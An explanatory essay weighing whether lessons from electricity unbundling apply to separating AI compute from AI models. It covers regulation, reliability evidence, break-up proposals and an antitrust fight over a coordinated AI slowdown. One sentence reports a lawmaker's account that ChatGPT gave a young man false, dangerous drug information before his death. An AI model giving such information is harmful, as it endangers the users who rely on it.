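# Where the comparison between electricity unbundling and splitting AI compute from AI models breaks down

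## How electricity was unbundled, and what splitting AI compute from AI models would mean

Electricity unbundling means splitting an integrated electricity company into separate businesses that make power, carry it and sell it. Before the 1990s, one company, private or state-owned, usually did all three for everyone in its territory. Many countries then split those companies up, hoping that competition between power plants would lower costs. *Restructuring the Rate Base* (Cicala, 2025) reports that generation costs in the United States appear to have fallen after the reforms, but that consumers do not seem to have benefited. Economists have also studied whether supply remained as reliable after the companies were split.

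Electricity comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because of reliability. A few large companies own both the data centres on which AI runs and some of the models that run there, and some policymakers want to make them give up one or the other. This raises the question of whether the companies on either side of such a split would still spend enough to prevent serious failures. In electricity, failure means that power stops reaching customers, while in AI it means serious harm, or a serious loss of control or security, when a model misbehaves or when someone misuses or steals it. Thirty years of experience with power companies could be a guide if the two industries are alike in the ways that matter.

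### One company, four stages

*The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring* (Borenstein and Bushnell, 2015) divides the industry into four activities. Generation produces power in plants. Transmission moves it long distances over high-voltage lines. Distribution lowers the voltage and delivers the power through local lines, and retail involves buying power in bulk, setting rates and billing customers. A system operator must also keep supply equal to demand from second to second, or service breaks down. In an integrated company, the system operator was another department.

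In the industry's first years, Cicala writes, separate companies ran incompatible networks for lighting, appliances and trolleys. Alternating current and large central power stations then made larger systems more economical, and the small networks gave way to what Americans call investor-owned utilities. Each was a private company with a monopoly over its territory and prices set by a state commission. In some places a city or the federal government ran the system instead. *Restructuring and Reliability in the Electricity Industry of OECD Countries* (2020) also draws a planning argument for integration from the economics of transaction costs. A new power plant is worth little without the line that connects it. A single owner can plan the two together, while separate owners have to negotiate a contract and rely on each other to build on time.

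How the commissions set prices matters for everything that came later. Under cost-of-service regulation, a commission added up the utility's costs and divided by expected sales:

p = (V + sK) / Q

Here V is spending on fuel, wages and other running costs. K is the value of the plants, lines and equipment that the company owns, known as the rate base, and s is the rate of return that the commission allows on it. Q is the quantity of electricity the company expects to sell. The company recovers its running costs from customers without profit, but it earns s on its capital. Suppose the commission allows 10% and the company can raise money at 7%. Each extra $100 million of equipment then brings shareholders about $3 million a year while it stays in the rate base at that value.

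This rule gave utilities a reason to build extra capacity, and in the early 1990s much of the United States had large reserve margins, meaning far more generating capacity than peak demand required. Spare plants are expensive but help prevent blackouts, and customers paid for them through their ordinary bills. The surplus also shaped the politics of reform, because regulated prices reflected the average cost of all those plants, while producing one more unit of electricity cost much less. Large industrial customers wanted to pay that lower amount. Borenstein and Bushnell argue that this wish to shift the costs of past investment onto others did more to bring about restructuring than any hope of efficiency.

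### Separate accounts, separate management, separate owners

A government can split an integrated company to different degrees. The mildest option is to require separate accounts for its power plants and its wires, so that a regulator can check whether one is subsidising the other. Separate management puts different staff in charge of each business and limits what information they may share. Ownership unbundling requires the company to sell one of the businesses.

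The United States adopted a form of separate management in 1996, without requiring companies to sell their plants, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, issued Orders 888 and 889. According to a 2024 retrospective by the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that sells both power and transmission, a company that owned plants and lines could previously sell power and transmission as one package and favour its own plants when rivals wanted room on the lines. Order 888 required transmission owners to file a public tariff, carry other companies' power on a first-come, first-served basis, and sell transmission separately from power. Order 889 required utilities to offer transmission through an open online system and set standards of conduct that restricted the non-public information power staff and transmission staff could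 share.

FERC had no jurisdiction over BPA, which complied voluntarily and got mixed results. New generators connected to its lines, and rival sellers often undercut its prices. BPA cut costs to compete, including investment in the grid, even as use of the grid grew by about a third. Dennis Metcalf, a former manager of transmission rates at BPA, thinks the added complexity may have made the system less reliable. This account is one agency's recollection and has no outage figures to support it, but it shows a plausible way for competition in selling power to reduce investment in the grid.

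Borenstein and Bushnell judge that FERC's access rules had mixed success at best. They think much better of the independent system operator, a non-profit body that controls the use of transmission lines without owning them. It approves power plants' operating schedules and adjusts supply in real time to keep the grid in balance. Since it has no plants and no retail customers, it has no reason to favour any company. Several states that never seriously considered breaking up their utilities still ended up in one of these regional bodies.

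Ownership unbundling happened through the states. Some required utilities to sell their power plants, but the buyer could be an unregulated affiliate, so "divestiture" did not always mean an unrelated owner. Of the 123 utilities in Cicala's data, 44 gave up some or all of their plants, including nuclear reactors. Those 44 held about $150 billion of generating assets before 1997 and had kept only about $25 billion of them by 2002. Independent producers generated 1.6% of US electricity in 1997, 25% in 2002 and just under 35% in 2012. Most state plans fully compensated utilities for plants that were worth less on the market than on their books.

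The movement stalled after California's crisis of 2000–01. Wholesale prices soared there while a freeze on retail rates kept the two largest utilities from passing on the cost, and one of them, Pacific Gas & Electric, went bankrupt. The Southeast and much of the Pacific Northwest largely kept their old ownership structure. Local distribution remained a regulated monopoly everywhere.

The separated companies invested less in their plants. Yozwiak (2025), in *Gold-Plate or Glint*, followed 800 fossil-fuel plants from 1990 to 2010, of which utilities sold or transferred 273. After divestiture, a plant was on average 9.1% smaller than comparable plants that stayed under regulation, or 47 megawatts on an average plant of 522. Yozwiak estimates the avoided investment at about $25 billion and considers it an efficiency gain, because the divested plants used fuel as efficiently as the others and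 the revenue they lost by running fewer hours was probably less than the saving. The gap was much wider at plants that probably served peak demand (12.4%) than at those that probably ran around the clock (3.5%). Grids also rely on peak plants in emergencies, and the lost revenue reflects the value of that service only at its market price.

Investment in the wires went up after restructuring. Cicala compared utilities that had given up their plants with nearby utilities of similar size that had kept them. After nine years, the average restructured utility held $0.45 billion, or 9.5%, more transmission and distribution capital than the comparison predicted, most of it in local distribution. The wires were still under cost-of-service regulation, so each extra dollar of capital, K, still earned the allowed return, s, and with the plants gone, utilities had few other places to invest. Capital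 in the plants shrank once they lost their guaranteed return, but the growth in the wires means it would be wrong to conclude that separated companies simply invest less. Cicala does not claim that customers got better service in return. The utilities may have made improvements that people value, or they may have overpaid for equipment that sits in warehouses.

### Reliability after restructuring

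*Restructuring and Reliability in the Electricity Industry of OECD Countries* provides the clearest numbers on spare capacity, covering 15 countries from 1987 to 2013. It uses a reserve factor, which is the maximum available generating capacity divided by peak demand. The factor averaged 1.19, meaning capacity exceeded peak demand by 19%. Going from no vertical separation to the greatest degree in the sample was associated with a fall of 0.22. Opening the market to new entrants was associated with a fall of about 0.17, and privatisation with a rise of about 0.15, though the statistical evidence for that rise is weaker. The 0.22 is better read as the gap between the least and most separated systems than as a drop from the average to below peak demand, because the average already includes countries that had separated their industries. A lower reserve factor also doesn't necessarily mean outages,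 and where a country began with too many plants, the reform was meant to reduce some of the excess.

The evidence on outages is mixed. The same researchers found no significant link between vertical separation and network downtime from unplanned faults, but they had network data for only eight European countries from 2002 and three more after 2009, which is too few to rule much out. An earlier study that they review, of 14 European countries between 2001 and 2010, did find that network reliability fell with vertical separation. Yu and Pollitt (2009), in *Does Liberalisation cause more electricity blackouts?*, compiled blackouts from newspaper reports in Europe, South America and Asia for 1998 to 2007. They found that liberalisation had no significant effect on how often small blackouts happened, and they found no official investigation that listed it as a cause of the large ones. However,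 newspapers cover blackouts unevenly, and large blackouts are too rare for much statistical analysis. Overall, unbundling seems to have brought no obvious rise in everyday outages, but it probably reduced the reserves that help in emergencies. It is uncertain whether this lesson applies to splitting AI compute from AI models.

### Who owns the layers of AI

AI also has a production chain, with four layers. Specialised chips do the arithmetic. Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out time on them. Model developers use that computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models. Applications such as search engines, office software and coding tools make the models available to users. In the internet boom of the 1990s, websites and the telecommunications carriers they relied on belonged to separate sectors. Ramzanali stresses how different AI is in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*,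 an essay from the winter of 2025–26 that argues for separation. Three companies took nearly two-thirds of cloud revenue at the time, and each was present in all four layers.

| Company | Chips | Share of cloud revenue | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Designs its own | 29% | Its own, such as Nova Act | Online shopping, smart-home devices |
| Microsoft | Designs some of its own | 20% | Its own | Office, Outlook, GitHub |
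| Google | Designs its own | 13% | Gemini | Search, Maps, Drive |

Other companies are linked by investment. In late 2025 Microsoft was one of the largest shareholders in OpenAI, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had significant stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival among the developers without a large cloud business. Nvidia, the biggest chip designer, had invested in the cloud company CoreWeave and was becoming a major investor in OpenAI. OpenAI was also acquiring part of AMD, a competitor of Nvidia.

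Supply contracts make AI developers even more dependent on cloud companies. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, as coalitions in which the cloud company provides money and computing and the developer is the subordinate partner. "Subordinate" may be too strong, because a developer with all three large cloud companies as investors has alternatives, and OpenAI was plainly looking for other backers.

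Structural separation, a rule that bars one company from owning businesses at two named stages, would affect these companies very unevenly. Google would have to give up either its cloud or Gemini, while OpenAI and Anthropic would carry on much as before, buying compute from other companies. The AI industry already looks a little like US electricity in 2002, when integrated companies operated alongside independents, although the independents in electricity owned the plants and those in AI make the models. The rule would be harder to apply to companies that are only partly integrated. A law on ownership would have to state whether a minority stake counts, and a long supply contract can bind two companies closely without any shares changing hands.

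The milder forms of unbundling would also apply to AI. Separate accounts would show what Google's cloud division charges Google's own model team. Separate management, modeled on Order 889, would stop cloud staff from telling the model team what they learn about rival developers who rent Google's machines.

Kshirsagar argues that this information matters because a company that sells access to an AI model can see from the pattern of requests which of its customers' products are catching on, and it may already sell a competing one. An electric utility knew how many kilowatt-hours a factory used but had little idea what the factory did with them, and it was in no position to start manufacturing. When Netflix ran on Amazon's servers, Netflix brought its own software and Amazon supplied the machines. A compute provider with no models of its own would be in roughly the same position as Amazon was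 then, which is much closer to the power company's.

### Compute as generation and compute as wires

The electricity stages and the AI layers do not match one to one. Chip designers do not fit any of the four electricity stages; their nearest equivalent is a turbine maker. Applications somewhat resemble retail. Models have no counterpart, because no one in the electricity chain turns power into a different product before it reaches the customer. AI also has no equivalent of a grid's system operator. Compute, the layer on which the comparison is based, could correspond to either of two stages.

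Compute could correspond to electricity generation. Ramzanali describes computing as a commodity that companies generate at a remote site and deliver over a network, which makes the data centre a power plant and the internet the wires. Compute is then a costly input that several suppliers can produce, and a buyer can sign a long contract with one of them or spread its purchases. Policymakers would copy the American treatment of power plants, with free entry, market prices, and a sale of plants by companies that also serve final customers. Regulators would then worry mainly about whether producers build enough. Yozwiak's finding that power plants shrank once their owners lost a regulated return on capital is a poor guide to that, because compute providers have no such return to lose.

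The cloud could instead be compared to the wires. Besides a break-up, Ramzanali wants rules that would make cloud companies serve all customers on reasonable terms and treat them equally, as the law has required of railways and telephone lines and as Order 888 required of transmission owners. Such rules are meant for bottlenecks, facilities that everyone must use and rivals cannot sensibly duplicate. The cloud has some features of a bottleneck: high barriers to entry, economies of scale, and fees for moving data out that make it expensive to leave a provider.

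If compute is a bottleneck, the appropriate policy changes. American reformers deregulated the price of generation, but they kept the wires under price regulation and opened the transmission lines to all users. They mostly left the lines with their existing owners. A spun-off cloud company would have no model of its own to favour, but separation alone would not stop it from overcharging every developer that depended on it. An access rule or an independent operator might deal with favouritism without a sale.

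On present evidence, compute sits somewhere between the two. It is less of a natural monopoly than power lines, because a town has only one set of lines, while three large cloud providers compete and newcomers such as CoreWeave have entered the market. Compute equipment also has a much shorter useful life. Kshirsagar puts it at one to three years for today's AI chips, compared with forty to fifty for the power plants and lines of the 1920s and 1930s. Someone who bought a power plant in 1999 could run much of the same equipment for a long time, but the buyer of a cloud division would have to keep finding the cash to replace its chips.

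A separate compute provider could still survive that. Amazon's cloud business earned 66% of the whole company's profits, by Ramzanali's figures, while OpenAI expected annual revenue of about $20 billion, with no profit expected soon. On those figures, a split could leave model companies shorter of money than compute providers.

Whether compute is more like a power plant or a bottleneck may also depend on scarcity. A power plant normally competes with several others. In California in 2000 and 2001, capacity was tight, buyers had signed almost no contracts in advance, and plant owners could push prices far above cost, much as the owner of a bottleneck can. Compute could likewise be an ordinary input when chips are plentiful and a bottleneck when they are scarce. Long supply contracts give AI developers some of the protection that California's utilities lacked, but they are also a large part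 of the dependence on cloud companies that Kshirsagar objects to.

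## Three views on splitting AI companies and on what electricity shows

Supporters of a split think that a company owning both data centres and AI models has too much power over its rivals and too little financial discipline. Opponents can answer that one company plans better than two, and that a split would add competitors to a race that is already hard to slow down. A third view is that the duties a company must meet matter more than who owns it. In electricity, supporters could point to the independent producers that entered the market, opponents to the fall in spare capacity, and the third camp to the independent operators that balance the grid. But the supporters with detailed plans for AI argue mostly from banking, computing and the general law of utilities.

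### A Glass-Steagall for AI

In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) proposes a law that he calls a Glass-Steagall for AI. He directs AI and technology policy at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, and he wants Congress to have this law and several other reforms ready in case the AI boom ends in a financial crash. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. Congressional investigators had concluded that the risks of combining the two helped to bring on the Depression. The Act forced J. P. Morgan & Co. to split into two banks.

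Ramzanali sees a similar mixture in AI. Cloud and chip companies buy shares in model developers, which then spend the money on those companies' chips and data centres. Speculation about models therefore raises demand for data centres, and profits from older businesses such as search and online shopping help to pay for the data centres. He cites J.P. Morgan analysts who expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and estimated that the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $4 billion, although by March 2026 both had reported annualised revenue of about $19 billion. He argues that with separate owners, a cloud company would have much less reason to subsidise a developer and more reason to look for a range of customers. Developers would have to convince outside investors that the next model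 was worth its cost.

Under his rule, a company that develops AI models, or software that uses them, could not own data centres, chip factories or power plants, or the businesses that design and run them. It could still buy computing from a cloud company under an ordinary contract. He outlines how the rule would affect six companies.

| Company | What it would give up | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
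| Nvidia | Dozens of investments in model and application companies | Its chip business |
| OpenAI | Data-centre joint ventures such as Stargate, and its stakes in AMD and CoreWeave | Its models, its coding tool Codex and its start-up fund |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Google Cloud and the chip, energy, connectivity and data-centre divisions | Its software |
| Amazon | Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, which would take the chips, energy and data centres but no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI | Online shopping and the Nova Act model |
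| Microsoft | Azure, its cloud business, with the data centres, chips, energy and interconnection | Its software |
| SpaceX | Either xAI, the AI developer with which it had merged, or its planned data centres in space | The other one |

The rule would do more to independent developers than stop them from owning data centres. OpenAI would have to leave Stargate, and both OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some of their most important suppliers as shareholders. Ramzanali wants investment from suppliers to be harder to get because he thinks it feeds overinvestment. A developer with less of it might delay its next large training run or cut its safety work. Ramzanali does not try to settle which, because he is writing about financial crises and sets other kinds of AI crisis aside.

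Ramzanali's main precedent from computing is IBM. In 1969, under pressure from the Justice Department and private lawsuits, IBM unbundled its machines from their operating systems, and he dates the modern software industry from that decision. But IBM kept both businesses. The department had argued for a full separation and dropped its case after 13 years. The history is good evidence that selling two products separately can open a market, which is roughly what Order 888 did for electricity transmission, but it is weaker evidence that the seller has to give up one of the businesses.

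Ramzanali mentions energy as a precedent for separation only in a list of regulated industries that have such rules. He relies more heavily on utility law for the rules that should accompany a split. The market for models is even more concentrated than the cloud market, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google taking 88% of the revenue from foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. He therefore suggests that developers should have to treat application makers equally, and that cloud companies should have to treat their customers equally and check who they are. He would also require Nvidia to make its software platform work with other companies' products. For that idea he cites Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies.

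### A federal charter for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that it has not yet been introduced as a bill. Any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a license from Congress, while a new federal authority would grant charters to smaller ones. Companies would have to seek approval again every ten years, and they could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal would also ban interlocking boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals, which would make it harder for separated companies to restore their links by contract.

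At a conference on 1 December, Jayapal confirmed that her proposed split would apply to Amazon and agreed that AWS would have to keep either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems and divest the other (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

Jayapal's framework goes further than Ramzanali's plan, which would let Amazon's shopping business keep an AI model and let Alphabet keep both its search engine and its models. Under her framework, a chartered AI company could not take part in search or social media, or own a retailer. Alphabet would apparently have to separate its Gemini models from Google Search as well as Google Cloud. The framework does not define "AI company", however, and much would depend on that definition.

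Unlike Ramzanali, Jayapal presents separation as part of a safety policy. In *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), an article for The Capitol Forum, she argues that AI risks are "driven by underlying market structures, surveillance business models, and profit motives." Her office's announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), describes a handful of billionaires and technology giants in "a dangerous race to the bottom." On this account, concentration is one cause of unsafe AI, and breaking the giants' hold would let more responsible developers emerge.

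Jayapal's leading example doesn't fit the ownership part of her plan very well. The article opens with a 19-year-old who died after ChatGPT, by her account, gave him false and dangerous medical information about drugs. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and buys computing from other companies, so a rule against owning both clouds and models would have left OpenAI in charge of ChatGPT. The case is more relevant to other parts of her framework, which would require federal testing and approval of high-risk systems before release. Executives would also certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, an independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Jayapal takes these ideas from the supervision of national banks and the testing of nuclear materials and weapons, and Congress could adopt them without splitting any company.

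Senator Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI give half their shares to a public fund. Some would first have to separate their AI business from everything else they do. The bill's definition of an AI business covers data centres and chips as well as large models, so the separation would apparently leave vertical integration between compute and models intact. Amazon's shopping business would lose its AI, for example, but AWS could keep its models.

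### Compute as a utility

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, start from the law that governs networks, platforms and utilities. A company that supplies an essential service and also competes with its own customers can give its own business better terms, a practice they call self-preferencing. Their model is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying the commodities of companies in which they had a stake, so that railroads would serve all shippers equally. Under their similar proposal for the cloud, a compute provider would sell computing capacity as a commodity to anyone for any purpose, "like electricity", and would have no models or applications of its own to favour.

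They also think the rule would be easy to enforce, because a regulator can see whether a company is in a forbidden line of business. A rule of equal treatment is harder to enforce, because the regulator has to audit prices and service or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to accuse a supplier they depend on. But they want such rules in addition to a split, since a separated cloud company could still refuse some customers or charge them prohibitive prices.

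This is a strong argument against favouritism, but it depends on compute being a commodity like electricity, which a factory can buy from a new supplier without rebuilding its machines. Narechania and Sitaraman themselves observe that cloud providers are moving away from plain computing capacity towards specialised hardware and services, which developers find hard to combine or switch between.

Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about resilience. If a single company or location produces a vital part of the AI supply chain, its failure could harm critical infrastructure and the wider economy. This danger is real, but separating cloud from models would do little to reduce it. If Amazon sold its models, AWS would be just as large, and as many customers would lose service when it failed. Removing a single point of failure requires more suppliers at the same stage. The publicly owned cloud that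 Narechania and Sitaraman propose could help here, since they expect it to add to the diversity of suppliers, even if only slightly.

They make one concession to integration, in a footnote. If regulators decide that joint ownership of chips and clouds is desirable for good service, the law could keep those two together and separate them from the layers above. They do not claim that the benefits exist. Ramzanali's examples put the line in the same place, since AWS would take its chip division with it when it left Amazon. But the same reasoning could apply to the layers above. If one owner can usefully design chips and data centres together, it might also gain from designing chips and models together, as Google can. Both plans would end that arrangement. To justify the line, their supporters would need to show that combining chips and models brings smaller technical benefits, or a greater danger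 of favouritism, than combining chips and clouds.

The electricity reforms could have given these authors better evidence than a comparison with electricity as a commodity. Independent power producers grew rapidly after the American reforms, which shows that new companies can enter a market quickly once the incumbents no longer control it. Neither Ramzanali nor Narechania and Sitaraman use this to argue for separation. If they did, they would also have to address the rest of the record, including the smaller plants after divestiture and the California crisis.

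### The case against separation

One can argue against a split on the grounds that one company coordinates successive stages better than two can, or that more competitors make the race faster and more dangerous. A person could accept either claim without the other.

The classic coordination argument for common ownership in electricity is that a single owner can plan a power plant and its line together. AI developers likewise need enough chips in the right data centre at the right time. Common ownership could also make it cheaper to postpone a model after a worrying test result. A company that owns its data centre can rent the idle machines to others while it waits, whereas a developer with a long supply contract may owe the same payments whether or not it uses the machines. But an integrated company that has spent billions on data centres also has reasons to fill them quickly, so common ownership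 could either encourage or discourage caution.

According to the argument about racing, a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, while much of the benefit of its caution goes to the public. Senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged this problem in a July 2026 statement. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Having more companies could make the pressure worse, because any one of them can spoil a general slowdown. Researchers have used formal models of races to examine when this holds.

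But a vertical split does not by itself create another competitor. If Alphabet sold Google Cloud, one company would still make Gemini and another would run Google's data centres. The number of developers would rise only if neutral compute providers made it easier for new developers to start. Jayapal hopes for this outcome, which someone worried about racing should fear. They can agree on the prediction and disagree only about whether the new developers would be more careful than the existing ones.

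A split could also slow the race. If Ramzanali is right that cloud companies subsidise their favoured developers, ending the subsidies would leave less money for building ever larger models. Someone mainly concerned about speed would need to know whether this would outweigh the effect of new entrants. The comparison with electricity can't answer that, because power companies did not race to produce a more capable kind of electricity.

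### The dispute over an agreed slowdown

In September 2026 the leading AI companies tried to deal with the racing problem directly by discussing a slowdown together. The discussions weren't about splitting compute from models, but they prompted the fullest public arguments about whether competition makes AI less safe.

American antitrust law lets a company slow its own work, but competitors who agree to slow down together take an obvious legal risk, whatever their motives. Courts judge many forms of cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They are far harsher towards a "naked restraint", an agreement with no real purpose except to limit competition. Courts could see a joint slowdown for safety as either kind of agreement.

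On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Amodei wrote that the government would not have to join the companies' discussions but, because of antitrust law, would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports Altman's reply that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. OpenAI nevertheless asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could break the law, Abdullahi (2026) reported two days later in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust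 Law*. Some senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The first sign of the administration's view was hostile. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He objected that regulation would keep new companies out, while the exemption would let existing ones stop competing. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same complaint from the administration and describes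 the companies as seeking a broad exemption, which is more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They want to represent all such subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies had in effect agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. As Huamani reports, they object to a private agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an exemption.

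The plaintiffs' lead lawyer added that AI could "kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements. So he and Amodei both think AI may be extremely dangerous, but they draw opposite conclusions about competition. Amodei thinks competing companies cannot slow down enough without talking to each other. The plaintiffs think competition holds each company responsible. Their claim is plausible for harms that customers notice and can punish by leaving. It is much less convincing for harm to third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack, who may not be customers.

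Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a legal exemption for a joint slowdown, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes these experts without naming them. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask whether the agency would object. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E and author of *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

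One of the Chamber's experts gave a reason to doubt that ordinary law can cover a slowdown. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society defended a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to careless and unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law rests on the premise that competition is good, and a profession may not decide otherwise for itself. The argument for an AI slowdown is much the same. Companies can probably share test methods or information about attacks without suppressing competition, but an agreement to release models later is harder to defend.

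The dispute supports the claim that racing is a problem, since people inside the companies say so. It gives little support to the claim that vertical integration helps. The leaders of all four defendants reacted in broadly the same way, even though Google owns its cloud while Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on other companies' computing. Coordination would be easier with fewer developers, but that argument concerns the number of developers, not who owns the data centres. Sanders's bill shows how separate ownership and coordination can be. A public commission would vote half the shares in every large AI company, with public safety among its aims, but the bill forbids it to use those votes to coordinate competitors.

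### Duties instead of break-ups

If the problem with a private slowdown is that competitors agree on it among themselves, a public rule avoids that. Every developer would face the same test before release, so a careful company would not lose customers to a careless one. No company would need to change owners either. This is the best argument for imposing duties on AI companies before changing who owns them, because it addresses Amodei's worry about one company slowing down alone without accepting his remedy.

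Several participants in the antitrust dispute came close to this position. One expert the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted argued that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not protect the public, and that the best policy was regulation in advance. Another suggested a standard-setting organisation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) rejects the request for an exemption as a ruse but still calls for a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Altman's call for consistent federal requirements is similar, although he had a commercial interest in the outcome.

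Legal scholar Tim Wu made a similar choice between regulating ownership and regulating conduct in an earlier debate about the internet. Narechania and Sitaraman cite him for the view that an internet provider might reasonably own its physical network. He wanted a rule against discrimination to protect the companies that built services on that network. The equivalent for AI would let Google keep both its cloud and Gemini, but require the cloud to serve rival developers on equal terms.

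The support from electricity comes from Borenstein and Bushnell, who judged the independent system operator to be a much clearer success than the access rules alone. A state could join one without breaking up its utilities. The model also includes mandatory reliability standards. But Borenstein and Bushnell were writing about power, and the participants in the antitrust dispute about AI, so anyone who combines the two has to explain what an AI coordinator would control. A grid operator can tell a plant to produce more or less within minutes and see the result. A body that told developers to delay a release would have to judge how dangerous an untested system might be.

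Duties also have a weakness in that companies help to write them, a problem that separation partly avoids. Another of the Chamber's experts warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Ferguson's complaint about barriers to entry applies here too, since a large developer can afford a demanding approval process more easily than a new one. Supporters of separation would add that duties are hard to enforce on a company that controls much of the evidence. They can cite the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that access rules are not necessarily easier to administer than break-ups.

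### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much power a private company should have, but much of it depends on facts that evidence from electricity unbundling might help to establish.

Having more independent AI companies limits the damage from any one of them if most of the harm from a failure falls on the developer's own customers. But if a single stolen or misused model can harm people anywhere, each new developer is another possible source of disaster, and a common set of duties looks more valuable.

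The case for separation also depends on a neutral company being able to sell compute to everyone on similar terms. The more closely developers have to fit their models to particular chips and data centres, the more a split would cost. Whether new entrants are good news depends on whether their models compete by being safer or by being released sooner with fewer safeguards.

Both separation and duties require a way to tell whether safety is getting better or worse. An electricity regulator can count the minutes customers spend without power. If nobody can count AI safety failures in a comparable way, a government could split the industry and not find out for years that it had made safety worse, or enforce duties that companies formally meet without improving safety.

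The effect of a split on safety also depends on which companies do the safety work. If compute providers do an important part of it, a split could interrupt that work or make it more independent. If developers do nearly all of it, a split would affect safety mainly through their finances and competitive pressure.

Finally, someone has to pay for protection against disasters that may never happen. Under the old regulated monopolies, customers paid for spare power plants through their bills. AI companies have no such guaranteed income, whether or not they own their data centres. A split that took away cloud profits might leave developers less able to pay, but those profits protect the public only if the company chooses, or is legally required, to spend them on safety.

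## How failures spread in a power grid and in AI

When one power plant fails, it affects every other plant on the grid within a second, which is why companies that compete to sell electricity still accept orders from a common operator. Data centres and AI models are much more loosely linked. A cloud outage can stop many AI services at once, but the harm a model does spreads mostly by other routes, and a body like a grid operator would have little control over those routes.

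### Balance, frequency and inertia

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so plants have to produce what customers use at every moment. The current repeatedly reverses direction, and the number of full cycles per second is the grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz (Hz) in the United States. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) explains that frequency depends on how fast conventional generators spin, and that all of those on one grid spin in lockstep. If customers draw more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down together and frequency falls. If the plants produce too much, frequency rises.

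Generators are heavy, so they slow down gradually. The energy stored in their rotation, which engineers call inertia, makes up for a lost plant for a few seconds. Denholm and colleagues imagine 30 identical plants of 1,000 megawatts (MW) together serving 30,000 MW of demand. When one fails, demand stays at 30,000 MW, so each of the other 29 plants has to supply about 34 MW more than its fuel provides, which it draws from its spinning machinery.

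A short formula gives the rate at which frequency starts to fall:

rate = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power lost, and S is the combined capacity of the generators still running. H is how many seconds a generator could produce its full output from stored energy alone, so H × S is the total energy stored in the system's rotation. The 2 appears because that energy depends on the square of the speed, so a generator that loses 1% of its energy slows by only about 0.5%. For a loss of 1,000 MW on a 50,000 MW system with an H of 4 seconds, the rate is 60 × 1,000 / (2 × 4 × 50,000), or 0.15 Hz per second.

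In most of the United States, automatic switches begin to cut off customers when the frequency falls to 59.5 Hz, less than 1% below normal. Falling at 0.15 Hz per second, the grid would get there in a little over three seconds. The smaller grid in Denholm and colleagues' example would take about two. Losing twice as much power roughly halves the time. The time doubles if the grid is twice as large, which is one reason to connect many plants over a large area.

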